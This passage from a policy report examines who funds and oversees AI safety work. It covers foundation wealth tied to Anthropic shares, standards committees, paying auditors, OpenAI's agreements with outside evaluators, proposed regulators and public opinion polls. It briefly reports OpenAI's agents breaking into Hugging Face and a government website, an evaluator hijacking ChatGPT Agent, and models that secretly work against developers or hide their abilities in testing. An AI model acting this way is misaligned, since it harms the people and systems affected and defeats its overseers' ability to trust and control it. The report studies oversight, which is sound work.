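| Foundation | $6 million | $3.6 million | Its total assets fall by 40% |
| AI company's employees | $2 million | $0.4 million | The same number of shares is worth 80% less |
| Government | $1 million | $1 million | No direct effect |
| Donor with no AI wealth | $1 million | $1 million | No direct effect |
| Total | $10 million | $6 million | |

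The group loses 40% of its income. If it has saved $5 million, enough to cover six months' costs, it can fill the $4 million annual gap for 15 months before laying anyone off. A crash that large would probably hurt other investments too. If the foundation's other assets fell by 30%, its grant would drop to $2.7 million and the group's income to $5.1 million.

The field's main donors are in a similar position to the foundation in the example. Good Ventures had about $10 billion before Anthropic's latest rise in value, so a $10 billion stake in the company would now make up roughly half of its assets. Moskovitz also had a personal fortune of about $11 billion, according to Forbes India, which gives Good Ventures more protection than the invented foundation has.

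A stake that grew from $500 million to $10 billion and then lost 80% would still be worth $2 billion, four times its value in November 2025. Such a fall would mainly endanger groups that had hired staff and signed leases on the assumption that the peak would last, as some grantees of the FTX Future Fund did. Coefficient has been urging its best grantees to plan larger budgets, which makes it more important to pay them in advance or promise the money for several years.

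Stan argued in September 2026 that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If so, a crash in valuations could reduce funding for outside scrutiny just when an AI company that had lost most of its value might also cut its own safety team. But this is more a possible future than the present. Moskovitz made his first fortune at Facebook and began donating to AI safety years before Anthropic existed.

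### The grants to OpenAI and Redwood Research

In 2017 Good Ventures gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. That was more than half of what the OpenAI nonprofit spent in all of 2018. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025), which gave the funder a say in how the laboratory was run.

The funder did not keep its influence over OpenAI. The company became more of a business, and Moskovitz fell out with its leaders, according to the New York Times article that Jacobine quotes. Neither he nor Good Ventures owns shares in OpenAI, so they had no financial reason to welcome its success. The grant may have helped build one of the companies whose products safety researchers now investigate. But a safety-minded director may have influenced early decisions in ways that outsiders can't see, and OpenAI would probably have found money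 elsewhere. Tuna says they gave "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money". A funder that expected AI to be so important could still have asked what would happen if the lab started making money.

Redwood Research is a better example of the benefits of philanthropic funding. After OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the attack. Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Redwood had staff with the right skills because Coefficient had funded it for years when few customers would have paid for its work.

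Reports differ on how much money Redwood gets from Coefficient Giving. Smith mentions a $36 million grant made in November 2025. In September 2026, Coefficient wrote that its staff had recently recommended more than $70 million over two years. These are probably separate grants totaling more than $106 million, but the larger sum may include money from the earlier grant.

Redwood could criticise OpenAI without putting its main source of income at risk. Its independence would be harder to maintain if it investigated Anthropic, since Good Ventures owns Anthropic shares and some of Coefficient's future donors may work there. Even in the OpenAI case, a suspicious reader could point out that Redwood's main backer has a stake in OpenAI's closest rival. Nothing suggests that this influenced the investigation, but it shows how hard it is to find an investigator with no financial link to any AI company.

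### Money from the companies themselves

The best-known study of industry money in AI research is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, which compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry. Tobacco companies funded academics partly to look responsible, partly to influence which questions researchers asked, and partly to find scientists whose views were useful to the industry. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' funding can serve the same purposes. They searched the CVs of AI researchers at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of the researchers whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

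Counting the researchers who have financial ties to the industry doesn't show whether those ties changed what they found. Researchers can take a company's fellowship as students and spend the rest of their careers criticising the company. A company may also fund the best-known academics simply because they are the best known.

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared the conclusions of 106 review articles with their authors' funding. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. A similar study of AI safety could compare how evaluators with and without ties to a company judged the same model. There may be too few evaluators for that yet, and most of them have some tie to the industry.

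*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examined 100 highly cited papers from two major conferences. Ties to technology companies became much more common between 2008–09 and 2018–19, and the papers emphasized performance far more often than they discussed possible harms. Companies may have caused some of this emphasis by choosing what to fund, but researchers who already cared most about performance may also have been most likely to join a company. The same two explanations could apply to the gap that Strauss and colleagues found between company and university research on medical uses of AI.

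AI companies can gain influence over evaluators by giving them access to models as well as money. According to Protos, the testing group METR says it refuses money from AI laboratories, but they give it a lot of free use of their models. An evaluator that loses a donor can look for another, but only the developer can provide early access to an unreleased model. An evaluator that fears losing this access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it takes no money from the developer.

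One critic of Anthropic's programme for nonprofits, quoted by Fortune, thinks governments should do their own research on AI's benefits and harms instead of relying on the companies. This would make the research more independent of the industry, but government institutes that test models still need the developers' cooperation.

### Have the funders bought influence over policy?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping pay the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The concern was that a billionaire's foundation was placing people who shared its fears in the offices that write AI policy, and that those fears benefited the leading AI companies by drawing attention away from present-day harms and smaller competitors.

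Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, made a broader charge in September 2026. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares fund both METR, which assesses Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about the dangers of AI. He argued that this journalism raises alarm, which creates demand for evaluators and regulation, and that Anthropic benefits. Bass (2026) called this "a regulatory capture machine" and asked Congress to investigate. His post drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos, which did not check whether his claims were true.

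Some of the links are real, since Coefficient funds METR and gets most of its own money from Good Ventures. But Bass also wrote that METR was on Anthropic's payroll, which is wrong if, as METR says, it refuses the companies' money. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the foundation, with "no personal benefit", and Berger said the shares did not literally go to Coefficient. Berger's reply is weak because Coefficient recommends how Good Ventures spends its money, regardless of which one holds the shares.

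A rough calculation suggests that METR has little financial reason to flatter Anthropic. Suppose a critical report lowered Anthropic's share price by 1%. A foundation with $20 billion in assets, including a $10 billion stake in Anthropic, would lose $100 million, or about 0.5% of its assets. METR announced $71 million of new commitments over six months. If all of that came from Good Ventures and fell in proportion, METR would lose about $355,000. A reputation for hiding problems would probably cost it much more. Good Ventures would lose the full $100 million, so its leaders have a much stronger incentive, which could affect their choice of evaluators.

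Bass's theory also holds only if alarm about AI is good for Anthropic's shares. Mild regulation might help them if smaller rivals found it harder to comply. But safety advocates protested against the listing, and Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, used one protest to demand a ban on self-improving AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Such a ban could wipe out much of the company's value. Moskovitz himself has said publicly that AI and Anthropic are advancing too quickly for society to control.

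The charge that funders wanted to influence policy is much easier to support. Forbes India reports that Tuna and Moskovitz pay for policy advocacy and even lobbying, and they are open about this aim. In the thread started under the name lukeprog, Muehlhauser credits much of the concrete progress on AI risk to dozens of people who have worked for years, mostly behind the scenes, on measures such as export controls for chips and the European Union's draft code of practice. He meant this as a defence of quiet expertise, though a critic might take it as an admission of the charge. He also pointed out that Horizon's fellows regularly work with Republicans.

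Berger's main answer is that someone has to do this work before governments are ready. He told Smith that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff, that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves, and that people trained with philanthropic money could later work for regulators. He also thinks philanthropy should support ideas that have strong ethical arguments but that most voters would not yet back.

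Donors can fairly defend paying for research and training on the grounds that most voters would not yet back it. This defence is less convincing when unelected donors pay for policy staff, because the lack of voter support is what worries critics. Much depends on whether legislators and the public know who is paying, and whether groups with other views can afford to be heard.

### Safeguards

As one safeguard, Coefficient by default passes its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. Manifund cites the charity as saying that such investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Because the charity has no part in AI policy, it can profit from an AI company's success without being tempted to protect the company from regulation.

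The arrangement has two weaknesses. Coefficient already gives the charity a lot of money, including $212 million in August 2026 (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If donated shares became very valuable, Coefficient could give the charity less cash and spend the difference elsewhere, so it would still benefit indirectly. It could fix this by promising that gifts of shares won't replace its normal grants. The second, more important weakness is that the rule appears to cover companies Coefficient invests in, but not the Anthropic shares Moskovitz bought in 2021. In September 2026 he said those shares were still in the foundation. Good Ventures could reduce the conflict by selling them gradually and buying a broad mix of investments, which would also protect its grantees from a crash.

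Astralis, the European pooled fund, has a stricter rule. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy, and says that no single donor dominates. This addresses company influence and reliance on one donor, but it may still let in AI wealth, because an outside investor who got rich from AI shares is neither a company nor an employee. If every safety funder adopted the rule, the field would have to turn away the Anthropic founders' $112 billion in pledges and anything the company's other employees might give.

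Recusal is a simpler safeguard. People stay out of decisions that affect their own interests, as Paul Christiano does over OpenAI at CAISI. Grantees can similarly avoid funders with whom they have conflicts of interest. A participant in Muehlhauser's thread recalled that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, once avoided Open Philanthropy's money for this reason. Recusal works well when one person has a conflict and a colleague can take over. It doesn't help much when the whole organisation depends on the same assets, or when so few people know the subject that the replacements are friends of the people who stepped aside.

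Having more donors reduces the power of any one of them to end a group's work. Coefficient has been advising other donors, who gave more than $300 million on its recommendation over two years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Most of that went to global health, and the newest potential donors to AI safety are people who own Anthropic shares. A researcher with ten donors who all own shares in the same company is freer to offend any one of them, but has little protection if the share price collapses or her findings threaten the company.

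For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how to detect AI systems that escape human control. They concluded that steady funding from outside the industry was the most useful structural step towards independent monitoring, and that philanthropists could pay for it now. Money from the foundation Good Ventures would count as outside funding if only AI companies are excluded. If wealth from AI shares is excluded too, a monitoring body would have to check where each donor's wealth comes from, and might find that government money was the only large source left.

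## Who sets the standards for AI development, and who pays for that work?

Even a monitoring body with no financial link to the industry would need rules to check companies against. Committees of specialists write many of these rules as standards, which developers follow voluntarily or because a law refers to them. The specialists' employers usually pay for their time, so organisations that can spare staff have the most say. Companies often pay for the checks on whether they follow the rules.

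### How a standard is made

The main international committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which the standards organisations ISO and IEC set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts to write the text. A standard usually takes about three years:

1. A member proposes a subject. The members vote on whether to start, and several of them have to promise experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes a draft.
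3. The national bodies comment on the draft, and the working group deals with the comments.
4. The national bodies vote on the revised text, sometimes twice.

A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's active members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If the active members vote 19 to 5 in favour and nobody else votes, the draft passes with 79% support and 21% opposition. But if another 16 countries also vote and 6 of them object, 11 of the 40 votes (27.5%) are negative, and the draft fails.

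The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI. A company can hire a certification firm to confirm that it follows the standard. The certificate covers procedures, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model if it followed its own approval process.

The committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission requested them in 2023, listing ten subjects, including risk management and human oversight. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Companies may ignore the standard, but then they have to prove compliance another way, which is usually slower and riskier. JTC 21's work mostly concerns high-risk uses such as hiring. A separate code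 of practice covers general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

The US standards agency NIST publishes guidance after public consultation, without a vote by national delegations. Its 2023 framework for managing AI risks is voluntary, but state laws can give it legal effect. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, let companies cite compliance with the framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as part of a legal defence.

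CAISI, NIST's testing centre, works through voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and they finished it by 1 August. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the White House would not say whether it would publish the text, and companies that weren't briefed might have to decide whether to join without reading it.

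AI companies can publish recommended practices faster through their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, because they don't need anyone else's consent. But non-members don't have to accept those practices, and Elon Musk's xAI was the only major developer outside the Forum in July 2026, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

### What it costs to take part

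Standards bodies get most of their income from membership fees and sales of their documents. ISO/IEC 42001 costs about 200 Swiss francs, which is little for a company but an obstacle for a citizen who wants to know what the rules are. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public should have free access to standards that support EU law. If sales fall as a result, standards bodies may have to charge their members more, which would make it harder for small organisations to join.

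The largest cost is the experts' time, which doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. As a rule of thumb, a researcher costs their employer twice their gross salary, so a specialist on $180,000 who spends one day a week on a standard costs $72,000 a year, or $216,000 over three years. A large company can easily justify this if the specialist keeps one expensive requirement out of the text. A consumer group that wanted to spend a day a week on each of the Commission's ten subjects would need two full-time specialists, at $720,000 a year.

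Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, sorted 143 members of JTC 21 by employer for *Bias Baked In* (2025) and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies.

A headcount is a rough measure of influence, because national delegations cast the formal votes, and some members attend every meeting and write most of the text while others barely take part. Some consultants may also work for public bodies. But a headcount can also understate industry's influence, since a multinational can place employees in several national delegations, and academics with industry grants count as academics.

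The committees reply that they need people from industry, because a rule written without them might be impossible to implement. This is a good argument when the question is technical, such as how to measure whether a hiring system makes more mistakes about women than about men. It is much weaker when the question is how large a gap the law should tolerate, because no one on the committee, including engineers from a company that sells the system, has a special claim to decide that.

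Under a 2012 regulation, the EU helps fund groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in standards work. These groups can join European committees and comment on drafts, but they can't vote. The funding lets a union official attend meetings, which helps a lot when a draft would obviously harm workers. But it is far less than a group would need to follow ten subjects closely for several years, and a group that misses the early drafts has to argue against text that everyone else has already agreed on.

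### Who pays the auditors?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade the mortgage securities they were selling. A bank that expected a poor grade from one agency could try another, so a strict agency risked losing customers. The agencies gave top grades to many securities that later collapsed.

AI developers and their evaluators have a similar relationship. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside tests of the company's models before release, since GPT-4. OpenAI offers to pay evaluators or cover the cost of using its models, though some decline, and it says that payment never depends on the results. That rules out paying for favorable findings, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be agreeable. So does METR, because it needs access to the companies' models even though it doesn't take their money.

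In Gujarat, India, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013). For about half the plants in the study, they picked the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

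Copying this for AI would be difficult. Evaluators of AI models still disagree about what to measure, whereas pollution has a legal limit and a second inspector can measure the same chimney. Too few evaluators can test the most advanced models for random assignment to work. A central fund would be easier to copy and would at least stop a company from choosing its evaluator by price and temperament.

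An evaluator's access matters as much as its funding. An evaluator with a customer's access can only prompt the finished model, while one with access to earlier versions, training data and staff can also investigate why the model behaves as it does. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example from July 2025. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and later found two security flaws in it. CAISI first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but after more work it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time.

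### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. In September Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

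| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It can talk only to approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed, with a second study still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first, and no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
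| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

This is a clear improvement on the July investigation. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and unfinished versions of models among the things evaluators may see, depending on what each study needs.

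The rules on what Apollo can publish about OpenAI show how a company can allow a critical report and still shape it. The blogger Zvi quotes Apollo's account of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an OpenAI employee mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

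Under these rules, OpenAI can't easily force Apollo to announce that there are no problems. But readers may be unable to check Apollo's findings if the evidence stays secret. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) also reports that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to, so a problem elsewhere could go unnoticed.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that staff help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and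 that they can ask to speak to more people.

According to Zvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. The researchers are in a dispute with the company over information they shared with an outside safety project, and Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the published terms support the researchers' main point. An employee studying the same questions would not need permission to talk to colleagues.

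Zvi points out that none of the four studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That would be the most familiar kind of audit, and would mostly involve internal records and staff interviews. OpenAI has good reasons to keep some secrets, since a leaked model or training method could do serious harm, but those reasons don't explain why this check is missing.

Money affects the four evaluators differently. OpenAI will supply Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power for their tests. Goodfire is a start-up, and Zvi thinks its work looks much like a contract job for OpenAI, but he also relays a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI worth over $5 billion. If the report is true, Goodfire is probably not desperate to please OpenAI.

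### The Accord and the state laws

OpenAI says these studies also help it meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company is supposed to monitor its models, give an internal team the power to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole system.

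The accord is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout and contains no penalties, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies have since agreed to some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they will hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

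Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as banks did with rating agencies, and reports to a committee of its own board. A company that missed every deadline would not break any law. Missing them might still embarrass the company, and journalists and shareholders can ask about a specific promise it signed.

AI Central sees the Accord as an attempt by large companies to write future laws in their own favour. The Accord mentions that its measures might later become law, and the signatories already have safety teams and board committees that smaller rivals would have to build. The worry is reasonable, but legislators could easily exempt small developers. It is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that the Accord demands almost nothing, because rules that weak would cost rivals little.

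Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with the choice of auditor. One of them, SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. That protection would give companies a strong reason to take part, but also a reason to seek the most lenient certifier, and it could make it harder for people harmed by a certified model to win compensation. The scheme would work only if the state withdrew licences from lax organisations.

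AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report misconduct. Such a register can remove dishonest auditors, but it does little about the commercial pressure on honest ones to avoid findings that would lose them customers.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large developers to get outside audits rather than leaving them voluntary. This means a company can't cancel an audit because it expects bad news. But the requirement alone doesn't make the auditor independent. Companies have had to get outside audits of their financial accounts for decades, and they still pay the auditors themselves.

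California may also go further. In November, the state unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Governments can also affect evaluators unintentionally. AI Central reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, plans to compel testimony from METR as well. The public may learn something important from the testimony. But a company that expects a regulator to see whatever it shows an evaluator has a reason to show less, unless the law requires it to give evaluators access.

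### A regulator for frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a new body to test the most advanced AI models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but could later be required to pass the tests before selling them in the United States. Most of the board would be independent technical experts. According to TechCentral, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea within a day.

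Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that month that White House officials were also considering an independent regulator with industry input. They drafted an order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

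The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight, by early 2027. The authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June for a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation. Australia announced its own plan on 10 November, after OpenAI's agents got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a new regulator that could require developers to allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly.

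| Body | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Who can enforce its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Its member firms and its board | Member firms | FINRA, under a federal regulator |
| Hassabis's proposal | Unsettled, but with a mostly independent board | Mostly AI companies | Nobody at first, later the US government |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | A working group of the three companies is considering names | Presumably the companies | Unsettled |
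| Amodei's federal agency | The government | Congress would decide | The agency, by blocking unsafe models |
| Australia's regulator | The government | Not announced | The regulator, with significant penalties |

FINRA can discipline brokers because the law requires most of them to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The companies' plan would create a similar private body, but without legally required membership or federal oversight. A developer that disliked a ruling by the Standards Authority could presumably leave. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the Authority's enforcement powers have not been set out.

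One big advantage of industry funding is that there is a lot of it. FINRA had operating revenue of $1.62 billion in 2024, including $959 million in regulatory fees from member firms, according to Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects*. A tenth of FINRA's operating revenue would be about twice UK AISI's planned annual budget. Industry funding is also less corrupting when companies must pay a fee that someone else sets, because they can't then punish a strict inspector by withholding the money.

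But compulsory fees have not made FINRA strict with everyone. Tech Trenches cites a study by the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read all FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had sanctioned only 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger. It seems unlikely that investment bankers behaved unusually well in the years around the financial crisis. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, concludes from the history of financial regulation that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, 2026).

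Hassabis's body would also depend on the companies for knowledge. They would help develop its first tests, and it would build its own secret tests only later. A company that knows the test questions can train a model to pass without making it safer. According to 李, the working group has discussed Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, as possible scientific advisers to the Standards Authority. Both know the subject well, but Barnes could end up advising the body that certifies METR, and Christiano could end up advising the body that sets rules for OpenAI.

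李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry fear that the founders could write rules that keep rivals out. A body open to everyone would be fairer, but it would need agreement from companies such as Meta that have opposed new regulation.

American law may limit how much power a private regulator can have. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas examines this limit in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA, the private body that oversees brokerage firms, from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. If courts treated a private AI regulator the same way, the regulator could test a model and publish the result, but it could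 not shut a developer out of the market until a government agency had reviewed the decision.

A federal agency would avoid that difficulty and could block a model directly. It would still have to hire people whom AI companies can pay far more, and a president who thinks AI needs no restraints could appoint its leaders. Australia's regulator would face less risk of such appointments for now, but most frontier developers are based elsewhere. It could mainly threaten to fine them or keep them out of the Australian market, and the government has not yet said how large the penalties would be or which models the rules would cover.

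## Does the research serve what the public needs?

Polls in the United States, Britain and Australia show wide support for firmer control of AI companies, so a regulator like the one Australia plans would probably be popular. Safety funders already pay for some of what people ask for, especially independent testing. They spend much less on research about jobs, although most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Little of the money reaches the poorer countries where most people live.

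### What people say they want

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, asks about AI several times a year. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, in which 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly. Two-thirds had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten doubted that companies would develop it responsibly.

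Pew Research Center surveyed another 3,488 adults in June. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that 52% felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and that 71% expected it to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In a poll by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs within a decade, according to Semafor. More people should expect losses over 20 years than over ten, so the difference probably comes from the wording, the samples or the answers offered (14% chose "not sure" in Pew's poll).

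The best British survey covered 3,513 people in November 2024. NatCen, a research institute, ran it for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes using a randomly recruited panel. It asked about eight specific uses of AI rather than AI in general, and paid special attention to people whom surveys often miss, such as those with low incomes or few digital skills (Ada Lovelace Institute, *How do people feel about AI?*, 2025). In the survey, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025). Most respondents said they had already experienced some harm from AI (Computer Weekly, *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*).

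CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that a later Ada Lovelace poll found 89% support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers. According to TechRound, the poll also found that few people were comfortable with companies setting standards alone. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now propose to do roughly that. Support for a regulator would probably be lower if the question mentioned a downside, such as higher prices or a longer wait for a useful product.

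*Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (Safe AI Campaign, 2026) found that almost two-thirds of people in Australia think AI is moving too fast, and that their main worries are jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. The publisher campaigns for regulation, and its summary describes the 46% who think the risks outweigh the benefits as "most" people. People in some other countries are much less worried. *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, found that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, with about half in the United States and only 16% in South Korea.

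How people rank particular worries about AI depends heavily on how pollsters ask. The table compares three American polls. The first two are from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* and *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the third.

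| Poll | Task for respondents | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2024 | Rate how much each item on a list worries them | False information 66%, loss of human connection 57%, lost jobs 56%, bias 55% |
| Pew, June 2025 | Explain in their own words why they think AI's risks are high | Weaker human abilities and connections 27%, false information 18%, doubts that people can control AI 17%, crime and other malicious uses 11% |
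| Poll reported by RealClearPolling | Choose their biggest worry | Electricity costs 29%, blackouts 24%, lost jobs 21% |

Pew Research Center's written account of the open answers mentions neither electricity, which tops the third list, nor jobs, which rank high on every list that includes them. Electricity is presumably missing because few people think of it unless a pollster brings it up. The account does quote a schoolteacher who fears that children will stop developing their own curiosity and critical thinking.

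Pew put the open question only to the 57% of its 5,023 respondents who had rated the risks as high. About 10% of all adults gave control as their main reason for that rating without prompting. That is a lot of people for an idea once discussed mainly by philosophers and science fiction writers, but it doesn't mean they all fear a rogue superintelligence. The man Pew quotes on this point worried that society would regulate AI too slowly.

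### From a worry to a research question

A worry becomes a research need when someone could act on it but lacks knowledge that research could supply, and nobody else is funding that research. Concern about higher electricity bills mostly doesn't meet this test, because the main difficulty is political and regulators can already decide whether a data centre or its neighbours should pay for a new power line.

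Research can meet part of the public's need on jobs. A government that wants to retrain workers mainly needs money and teachers, and Americans broadly support teaching AI skills to workers and students, according to Gallup. But officials don't know which occupations will shrink first or how quickly, and economists could help them find out. Alignment researchers can contribute little here, because an AI system that follows instructions perfectly could still replace a translator.

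People also can't ask for research on dangers they have never heard of. Few patients would have told a pollster in 2018 that they wanted more work on messenger RNA, which became the basis of vaccines against Covid-19 two years later. Similarly, polls won't show demand for research on AI models that hide their abilities during testing if nobody has discovered the problem.

Experts can see such dangers earlier, but they miss things too. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 25% of AI experts were highly worried about lost jobs, compared with 56% of the public. The experts may know more about what AI can do, or they may feel safer, since 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally and 24% of the public did. The two groups nearly agreed on false information and bias. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which steers people towards work on AI risk, interviewed a Pew researcher about these polls and admitted that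 the public's concerns were "quite different than what I expected them to be".

Safety funding matches public wishes most clearly in testing. A Gallup poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and security, found majorities in favour of independent expert testing, government regulation and shared safety rules for companies. Coefficient Giving's grants to METR and Redwood Research fund people who could do such testing.

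### The case that funders have the wrong priorities

Researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies bias, privacy and other present harms, have long complained that money and attention go to speculative disasters instead. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both the ambition to build human-level AI and much of the fear of it to a family of movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. They connect these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that visions of utopia and extinction draw resources away from addressing current harms, such as the exploitation of low-paid data workers, and help companies escape responsibility for those harms.

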